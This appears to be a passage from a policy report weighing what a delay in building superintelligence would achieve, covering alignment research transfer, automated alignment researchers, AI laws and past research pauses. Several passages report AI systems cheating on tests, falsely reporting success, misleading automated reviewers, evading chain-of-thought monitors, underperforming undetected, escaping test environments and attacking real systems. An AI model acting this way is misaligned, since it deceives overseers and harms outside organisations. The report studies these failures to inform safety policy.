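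Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) uses three historical cases to explain why earlier experience may not be enough. One is the Viking 1 lander, whose software NASA could update after it reached Mars. In 1982 an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. NASA never regained contact, so it could not correct the mistake. A plan to fix a superintelligence after release has the same weakness if the system can interfere with the fixes.

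An AI system that cannot succeed in taking over has little reason to try, so its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about a system that could succeed. Spacecraft tests can also miss the conditions that matter. The Mars Observer probe benefited from earlier missions, well-understood physics and years of preparation, but it went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel and oxidizer had probably leaked and accumulated during eleven months in space and then exploded, and tests on Earth had not reproduced those conditions.

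France built the Maginot Line from the lessons of the First World War. French commanders expected a German force to need between three days and a week to cross the Ardennes forest, leaving them time to bring up troops. The Germans crossed too quickly, and France fell. Experience had misled the commanders by giving them confident false beliefs. Yudkowsky adds that France's many small encounters with German soldiers did not count as many attempts at fighting the war. Similarly, thousands of experiments on current models do not count as thousands of attempts at aligning a superintelligence.

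On this view, if a method fails on the first system that can take over, it does not matter that it worked on weaker systems or how close it came to succeeding.

This is a strong argument about what happens after a failure, but it does not show that incomplete research is worthless beforehand. If a year of work raises the chance of surviving the first attempt from 60% to 74%, as in the example above, the year was worth having even though the outcome is all or nothing. The argument holds against that example only if the gains researchers measure on weaker systems largely disappear in a stronger one. The table shows how the 40% risk changes with the share of the gains that carries over.

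| What carries over to the dangerous system | Chance of misalignment | Chance of missing it | Takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the gains | 70% | 60% | 26% |
| Half of the gains | 75% | 70% | 33% |
| A tenth of the gains | 79% | 78% | 39% |
| None of the gains | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Less misalignment, but what remains is better hidden | 70% | 95% | 42% |

The last row is the Maginot case, in which training removes the visible misalignment and teaches the remaining misaligned systems to conceal theirs. The research then leaves people slightly worse off than they would be without it.

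### How much carries over

Several alignment researchers, some of them quoted in the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, object that people can learn a great deal before the critical attempt. Paul Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot "from experiments and trial and error". Sam Marks argues that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to try again. *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) ties the critical attempt to the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems gain a decisive advantage over humanity. Carlsmith stresses that researchers can still learn from failures that do not kill everyone.

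Yudkowsky would not deny any of this. He writes that the Mars Observer would have failed earlier if NASA had known less. One of his defenders in the discussion says the question has always been whether researchers will learn enough, while critics keep arguing that they will learn something. Another participant replies that the disagreement is then quantitative, and that nothing in the post establishes how much carries over in the case of AI. That seems right. The examples of space probes and fortresses show that transfer can fail, but not which row of the table applies to AI.

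The case for substantial transfer is that capabilities grow step by step. There are many levels between a model that leaks private data and one that could kill everyone, and each new model tests whether the methods used on the previous one still work. If a tendency to pursue hidden goals grows along with capability, researchers should see clumsy versions of it long before it becomes dangerous. This argument is weaker if systems learn to reliably hide their goals well before they are able to take over. Between those two points, a lack of bad behaviour could mean either that the methods are working or that the systems have become better at concealment, so extra months would produce much less information than they would earlier.

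Speed also matters in Yudkowsky's own example. If the German advance had been slower, France would still have had only one war, but its troops would have had time to arrive. Similarly, a slowdown cannot remove the first attempt, but it can give people longer to respond to what they see before it. Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build superintelligence for a long time, so they conclude from the first-attempt argument that a delay must be long.

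### Carrying the work on with partly trusted AI

The other reply relies on the trustworthy automated researcher described in section 1. It would help people align a slightly better system, which would help them align the next one. Partial results would be very valuable if they were enough to start this chain. AI labour would also make the later months of a delay more productive.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), written for the UK's AI Security Institute, examines this plan. In its version, people first confirm that an initial agent is not scheming, meaning that it isn't pursuing a hidden objective. The agent then helps estimate the probability that its successor is not scheming either. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy the successor, and it joins the work on the next one. The chain is sound only if every assessment is right. If each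 has an independent 95% chance of being right, a chain of ten is sound about 60% of the time.

Bowkis and colleagues worry that alignment research done by AI agents could go wrong even if no agent sabotages it. The research includes many tasks that people judge badly, such as deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies for a strong one. Training an agent to win human approval on these tasks removes only the errors that reviewers catch. Agents also make mistakes that reviewers aren't used to looking for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. Because many agents share the same weights and training data, a hundred of their studies may contain far less independent evidence than a hundred human studies.

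Such errors already appear on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding problems, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success on such problems in 29%. People catch most errors like these today. In physics, later experiments usually expose the ones they miss, but a wrong assessment of alignment may not be exposed until a misaligned system is released.

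Automated research can fail in two ways. The agents and their human colleagues may find no method and know it, in which case the months were wasted but developers can still decide to wait. Or they may produce a convincing but wrong assessment, which pushes developers toward the wrong decision. Partly trusted assistants are therefore most valuable on tasks where somebody can check the result.

### Automated researchers in 2026

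Anthropic and its collaborators ran several experiments on tasks of this kind in 2026. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and one type of jailbreak (a trick for getting a model to comply with harmful requests). Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presented the experiment from section 1 in which the company's models outperformed two human researchers. The agents in that experiment worked on a question closer to superintelligence, which was how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it.

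A larger study followed in August. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten known failures to reduce, including deception, jailbreaks, power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a loophole in the goal instead of doing what the user wants). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor and sent the model to a separate program for scoring. It kept trying for up to 48 hours.

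Chen and colleagues tried to make the scores hard to game. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and an improvement on one counted only if the others also improved. They rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents and ran separate audits in which an AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour in multi-turn conversations.

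The agents reduced all ten failures. Their methods worked on the hidden benchmarks and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they did better than the untrained models in almost all audits. According to Anthropic's summary, the best method for deception closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human ideas closed 20%. In side experiments on sycophancy, the full set-up closed only 23% to 29% of the gap.

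The comparison with human researchers is skewed in the agents' favour. The 28 humans each had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison. Still, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, and they cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the humans. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

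For failures that people can already measure, research produces improvement within hours or days, so a delay of several months would be ample. Discovering the failures and building good tests for them takes longer. When the agents optimised against a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so broader improvement depended largely on the variety of the tests. Nobody has benchmarks for failures that have not appeared yet. Chen and colleagues also expect slower progress on failures that show up only when an agent works for days, because each experiment takes longer. They fear that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. On this evidence, a delay helps most if people spend it finding and measuring new failures.

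Another experiment in the study is directly relevant to the plan to have each model align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts by Sonnet 5, the early version scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after full training, scores 72%. Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples, and the result is encouraging, but the two models were almost equally capable (156 and 158 on a general index). The audit also covered only the ten chosen failures, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through heavy further training on other tasks.

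Chen and colleagues also confirmed cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a lucky score, but some disguised forbidden training data or tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of the reported results came from a cheating attempt. The study therefore supports using partly trusted assistants where scores are objective and monitors work, but it doesn't show whether they can be used for the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

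### When safety gains pull apart

Anthropic had no warning of the Mythos 5 incident from its tests. It had never tested models on an exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted targets. After the incident, it built such a test and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%.

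That is a large improvement over a short period, and Anthropic achieved it without finding a single root cause, though it suspects that changes to its training environments helped. However, the figure comes from a simulation, and the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. In this example, research lowered the chance of misalignment, and evidence from a real failure changed both the tests and the company's position. Anthropic says it supports a slower pace partly because real behaviour is hard to predict from tests. The incident also suggests that misalignment can go undetected, since the company learned about this gap only after a model had attacked real systems.

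With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the four routes improved and another got worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before acting, was harder to monitor. Astra was less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information and better at controlling what it wrote. Forkast reports scores for that control of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

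When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, and thinks that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also stresses that the model was following instructions, but these tests suggest that models' ability to conceal their behaviour from their developers may arrive early.

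In terms of the worked example, the chance of misalignment fell and the chance of missing it rose. If better training lowers the chance of misalignment from 80% to 70%, the chance of missing it can rise from 80% to 91% before the takeover risk returns to 40%. OpenAI's figures can't show which effect is larger, because flags on coding tasks are not probabilities of misalignment. If the system that counts the flags relies partly on the model's reasoning, some of the apparent improvement could come from that reasoning becoming less revealing.

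Gains in monitoring can be lost when a developer changes a model's design. Researchers spent months learning to read chains of thought, but this skill depends on models putting their reasoning into words. Astra uses looped Transformers, a variant of the standard architecture that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought readable.

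## What do governments, companies and the public gain from delay?

Even if the research is finished, companies would need time to negotiate a standard for readable reasoning, adopt it and let somebody check that they follow it. Kokotajlo argues more generally in Axios' *First look* that delay "gives society more time to prepare".

Delay benefits institutions in steps, whereas a safety team can use an extra month to run another month of experiments. A law does nothing until it takes effect, and an agency can't inspect anything until it has inspectors. An extra month is therefore worth a lot to institutions if a useful rule or tool becomes ready during it, and close to nothing otherwise.

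### How long a rule takes

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, that version would have taken effect 90 days after the governor signed it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and she signed it in December only after the legislature agreed to change it. She signed the changes on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year and a half after the legislature first passed it.

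Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety law on 6 July 2026. Its strongest provision, which requires yearly independent audits of the largest developers, takes effect only on 1 January 2028, almost 18 months later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the delay gives developers time to build compliance programmes.

The European Union is slower still. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and most duties for "high-risk" systems were due to start two years later. An amendment postponed them six days before the deadline. Developers of AI for certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment, now have until 2 December 2027, and those of AI for products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. Lawmakers explain in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that the technical standards were late and that member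 states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

These lead times are far longer than the proposed delays. A law first drafted at the start of Amodei's proposed 60 to 90 days would almost certainly not be in force by the end. Legislators can choose shorter lead times, as New York's 90-day clause shows, but that clause didn't survive. In practice, a short delay helps only if it extends past a date that a legislature has already set.

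### March 2028 and five months later

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*. The table shows what would be usable at the end of that month, five months earlier and five months later. Five months is the upper end of Lifland's estimates in section 1 for Amodei's waiting period.

| Rule or tool | Usable from | End of October 2027 | End of March 2028 | End of August 2028 |
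|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York: published safety frameworks, incident reports | 1 January 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois: developer disclosures, incident reports | 1 January 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU: duties for sensitive uses | 2 December 2027 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois: safety frameworks, yearly audits | 1 January 2028 | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU: duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | No | No | Yes |
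| Illinois: state agency's first report | By 1 January 2029 | No | No | No |
| Technology to verify a US–China deal, if work starts in January 2027 | January 2028 to January 2029 | No | 25% chance | 67% chance |

The last row comes from *AI 2040*. The scenario relies on technology that would let the United States and China monitor each other's data centres. In his account of the plan, *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander writes that this technology would take one to two years to get ready. The percentages assume that every finishing date in that range is equally likely.

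A delay from October 2027 to March 2028 would give Illinois's audits time to begin. Another five months would add only the EU's product rules, which have little to do with takeover risk. The two months Lifland expects for AI research itself would add no rules.

The verification technology is the exception, because its chance of being ready rises by 42 percentage points between March and August. But this depends on an early start. If work began only in March 2028, the technology would be ready in March 2029 at the earliest, long after a five-month delay had ended. Both governments would also have to agree to use it.

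The rules would be less advanced than they look in the table. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers must start following a published safety framework on the same day the audit requirement begins, so an auditor who looked at the end of March 2028 would have three months of compliance to examine. The Act sets no deadline for the first audit report, though a developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. Auditors must have access to experts in frontier-model safety and no financial interest in the company, and probably few qualify. So the five months after March could matter more for audits than the table suggests.

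Nobody knows when AI research will be automated, and the uncertainty smooths these steps just as uncertainty about difficulty smoothed the threshold in section 2. If the date is equally likely to fall in any month from January 2027 to December 2029, a five-month delay has a 5 in 36 chance (about 14%) of pushing it past the start of Illinois's audits, and a one-year delay has a 33% chance. Each month of delay is therefore worth the same on average, provided that the rule starts on time.

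### What the rules would change

The state laws apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires these companies to publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries matter for automated research because a company would probably use such a system internally before anyone outside could. Illinois has similar rules and also requires the audits, which New York and California do not, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

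But each developer sets its own risk thresholds. An auditor checks whether the company kept its promises, not whether they were enough. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

In section 3's worked example, developers who knowingly release misaligned systems account for 6 percentage points of takeover risk. A regulator with the power to block such releases would remove that risk immediately. The state laws might remove some of it by making it embarrassing or expensive for a company to ignore its own framework.

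It is also unclear whether the laws would require a company to report an event like the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the incidents that companies must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the laws define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack did little economic damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the same thing happened in 2027, a company could argue that it did not have to report it.

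Enforcement takes time too. When a national authority asks the EU's AI Office to act against an AI system that only the office supervises, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. If research became automated at the end of March 2028 and an authority complained that day, the authority might not hear back until the end of July.

### Promises that companies can take back

Companies can act much faster than legislatures, since a chief executive can announce a policy and apply it the same week, but they can also withdraw it just as quickly.

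Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company wants in place as its models become more capable. It used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge therefore no longer applies in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners and the pledge would have mattered most.

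Later in the year, after the summer's incidents, Anthropic promised the 14-day rule and the six-week postponement described in section 1. These promises are narrower than its old pledge, but specific enough for outsiders to notice if the company breaks them. Its commitments weakened and then partly strengthened within a single year, and the passage of time doesn't explain either change. Competition better explains the weakening, and the incidents explain the strengthening.

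From January 2027, New York's law makes such reversals slightly harder. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and it faces a fine if it doesn't follow its published framework. Anthropic could still drop a pledge under this law, but it would risk a fine if it ignored one that was still in its framework.

### Whether time or events raised the alarm

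Events in 2026 suggest that public awareness grows mainly when something goes wrong, though in principle it could grow a little with every month of delay.

The letter from AI company employees appeared within weeks of the July attack. On 25 September the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a dialogue about superintelligence (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Four days later President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, external auditors and board committees (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development*). On 5 October the New York City Council heard testimony on AI risk from company representatives and recently departed employees, KSAT reported. Washington had taken few such steps in the three years since the pause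 debate of 2023.

However, none of these responses is binding. The accord is voluntary, and the channel with China is only for talks. The binding rules came earlier, from ordinary legislative work. Pritzker signed the Illinois law days before the attack on Hugging Face, and New York's legislature had first voted more than a year before it. So the rules with penalties came from legislatures having time to work, whereas events led to quick promises.

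Quiet periods and crises can work together to change policy. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in a crisis and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready, and presents *AI 2040* as such a plan. Outside audits were already law in Illinois when the White House accord included them. That may be a coincidence, but it is what we would expect if politicians in an emergency adopt ideas that people developed in quieter months.

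The Hugging Face attack happened because companies had built agents capable of carrying it out. If a pause keeps companies from building more capable systems, it also reduces the number of alarming incidents, and support for the pause might then have to rest on memories of incidents in 2026. Researchers could partly make up for this by demonstrating dangerous behaviour in existing models under controlled conditions, though this would probably influence voters less than a real attack.

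The best sign that concern lasted at least a few months comes from the November 2026 midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. But voters angry about a nearby data centre would have given the same answer as voters afraid of an AI takeover. A single poll also can't show whether concern was rising or falling, and new incidents through the summer and autumn make it hard to tell how quickly concern would have faded without them.

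Concern doesn't automatically produce institutions, either. The Democrats won both houses of Congress, and incoming committee chairs have promised investigations of AI companies. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a select panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions.

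The length of a delay can also determine which government is in office when it ends. Americans next choose a president in November 2028, and the winner takes office in January 2029. A delay from March to August 2028 would end under the same president and Congress, while a ten-month delay from March would reach a new administration, which could be more or less willing to restrict AI.

People might also get used to the danger. If AI agents break into companies every few months and do little damage each time, voters could come to see such failures as a nuisance, like spam. This had not happened by the end of November, when state governors and Congress were still arguing over who should regulate AI, but four or five months is a short time to judge by.

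### Time for opponents

Opponents of regulation can use extra time, just as supporters can. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). New York's AI safety law also became weaker between passage and signature. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* calls the final version "narrower and less punitive".

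The EU's postponement supports the opponents' side in a different way. Governments had two years to prepare and still weren't ready, whereas the postponement took only about eight months to go from a proposal, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), to entry into force. Extra time is of little use to an authority that doesn't spend it hiring people and writing standards. Still, the same amendment made the law stricter in one respect by banning AI tools that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

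Colorado, New York and the EU all weakened or postponed rules that had not yet taken effect. Rules already in force did better. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment left the existing prohibitions and the duties for general-purpose models in place. Three cases are not many, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. Companies have more to gain from lobbying against a rule before they have hired the staff and written the documents needed to comply. If so, a long lead time gives institutions time to prepare but also gives companies longer to lobby against the rule.

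The fight over US state laws shows that opponents of AI regulation don't always benefit as time passes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws, and the next year the administration opposed the Illinois law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, had asked him to veto it. By the association's count, states enacted 131 of the 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025.

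Industry's best chance was in Congress, where a bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The bill that followed in July, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, the areas in which New York and Illinois had legislated.

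Then the Democrats won the midterms. On 19 November Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed letting state laws stand if they protect people more than the federal one does. Illinois's audits looked much safer from being overridden at the end of November than in July, probably in large part because of the election. The text of the new version hasn't been published yet, so nobody knows who would decide which law is more protective.

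Even the states' defenders may give up state authority over the risks that matter most for AI takeover. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that governors from both parties agreed on 22 November that Washington should oversee risks of national and international scope, while states govern how people use AI in areas they already regulate. Fiefia would also leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. A federal law on those risks could be stronger than any state law. But if Congress took authority over them away from the states and spent 2027 negotiating the details, there could be no binding audit of any AI developer in the United States by March 2028.

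## What have real pauses produced?

Scientists, governments and companies have paused research over safety fears several times. None of these pauses settled the question that prompted it, but several ended with rules or tools that people later used.

### Two pauses in biology

By 1974 biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what is called recombinant DNA. Nobody knew whether a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could spread cancer. That July a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The pause was to last until researchers had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading.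 The committee also called for an international meeting early the next year.

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They had little new data on the hazards, so they relied on the other exit condition, containment, and agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Riskier work would need better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Some experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, stayed off limits, but most of the work could resume after a seven-month pause. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded.

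Researchers did most of the work on the actual danger after the moratorium. They concluded that it was much smaller than they had feared, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines at the end of 1978. So the moratorium produced a way to work under uncertainty but didn't remove it. This suited the problem, because weakened bacteria are a safeguard whether or not the hazard is real, and they don't try to escape the laboratory. The organisers also narrowed the question by leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes.

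The second case is gain-of-function research, which gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In 2011 two teams made the H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause to let governments and the public discuss the work, but the pause lasted a year.

In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The pause was meant to last until the government had weighed the risks and benefits and adopted a new policy. The government asked an advisory board for recommendations and paid a consultancy for a risk assessment. In May 2016, the board reported that only a small subset of the research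 needed extra oversight. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such projects before funding them.

The pause in funding for gain-of-function research lasted 38 months, more than five times as long as the recombinant DNA moratorium. It produced a review procedure but no agreement on whether the experiments were worth the risk. The new panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until there was a new policy.

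Both pauses had a narrow subject and a body responsible for the result. They probably differed in length because of who was waiting for them to end. Berg's colleagues wrote the rules that would let them return to their own experiments, and they had a conference date to meet. The officials who worked on the funding policy lost nothing if it came a year late. The faster process also had a drawback, since the people who decided at Asilomar that the work could restart were largely those who wanted to do it.

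### The six months that nobody paused

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asking all laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. The signers wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, but they named no test for deciding when the protocols were good enough. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly.

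No laboratory paused in response. That April, Sam Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as compliance. Anthropic and Meta released more capable models that summer. Amodei thinks researchers could not have used the time well anyway (see section 1).

Anthropic published something like the protocols in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but no outside body could enforce it, as the signers had wanted. The letter itself didn't start a pause, which shows that a request can fail when there is no one to carry it out. It therefore provides no evidence of what a six-month pause would have produced.

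Many safety researchers then built their plans on promises like Anthropic's. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a retrospective on the forum LessWrong, describes the plan as its writer understood it in mid-2024. Companies would commit to stopping if their models became too dangerous, which would provide "time to burn". Researchers would use that time to get useful work from AI systems that could double or triple research productivity, then turn the work into technical and policy solutions. The writer thinks this last step got the least effort, because many people hoped to improvise it.

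The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development soon, but that companies might accept conditional limits. It also assumed that people could not solve alignment in time without help from AI. According to the retrospective, researchers largely carried it out, investing heavily in Anthropic, tests for dangerous capabilities, and alignment methods for current models.

By April 2026 the results were mixed. *Have we already lost?* was written by someone who helped draft the original proposal for scaling policies and now thinks voluntary commitments by single companies are unlikely to hold. It also reports that the more ambitious research, including attempts to reverse-engineer how neural networks compute their answers, has mostly not succeeded. Work on aligning current models by trial and error has gone better than the writer expected.

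No pause created these two years, but they are still evidence of what researchers do with time. Methods that help with existing models improved, while those meant to lead to a full solution did not. This fits the view that partial progress comes early and a solution is far off. But the account of progress is one person's judgement, written quickly, and a commenter objected that the plan belonged to one circle of researchers rather than the whole field.

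The writer's pessimism about company commitments also predates the summer. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it would hold back its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities. This may be the first time a leading laboratory has slowed one of its own models for that reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The delay is close to the original proposal, though it lasted only weeks.

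### Anthropic's freeze in April

The AI company pause that most directly addressed the causes of misalignment took place before the summer's incidents. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks in simulated environments and gets rewards for success. By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating these environments faster than it could check them, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each flag. The company had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning.

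In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the software and wrote a specification that every environment must meet. They flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as rewards that a model could win by cheating. Each repaired environment had to pass the new review before it could return to training.

The benefits of this kind of pause can last after it ends if staff use it to speed up reviews. Suppose 150 new environments arrive each week and reviewers can clear 100. After ten weeks, 500 are waiting. A five-week freeze clears the queue, but if nothing else changes, 500 are waiting again ten weeks after it ends. If staff use the freeze to raise the review rate to 150 a week, the queue does not come back until more than 150 arrive each week. Anthropic tried to speed up its reviews, but it admits that reviewers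 later dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

Anthropic has some evidence that the repairs mattered. It trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or could have exploited. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own rewards. None of the production models that Anthropic tested behaved as badly. The comparison probably overstates what the freeze prevented, because faulty environments were a far larger share of this model's training than the roughly one-tenth they would otherwise have been. Anthropic was also testing its own models. Still, the result supports a causal link between the faults staff repaired and how models behave.

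The company ran a security campaign at the same time. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, stopped work on most new product features and gave each team strict criteria to meet before returning to its old job. Most teams had met them by early summer. But the company had overlooked tests run by outside organisations. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into three organisations' real systems during such tests.

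### The summer pauses

After those incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It also stopped its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and wanted several. Staff built a classifier that, when a model tries to escape, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

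Anthropic also wrote practices for outside testers, who should have the model try to escape before the real test begins, confirm that the task is solvable, and phrase limits as instructions instead of claims about the environment. Anthropic restarted the tests once these measures were in place. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or a better classifier.

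OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face attack. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. The company used the pause to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

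The pause produced new detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to stronger automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff cannot rule out a real violation within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. The detectors and investigators continually use about 20% as much computing power as the activity they watch, and a company in a race might later be tempted to cut the monitoring.

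OpenAI's largest planned run was for future versions of Astra. The company held it back for longer, until it had more evidence of alignment and had met stricter requirements. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August while still holding back some smaller experiments, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It released Astra on 3 September, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model came from the company's largest training run so far.

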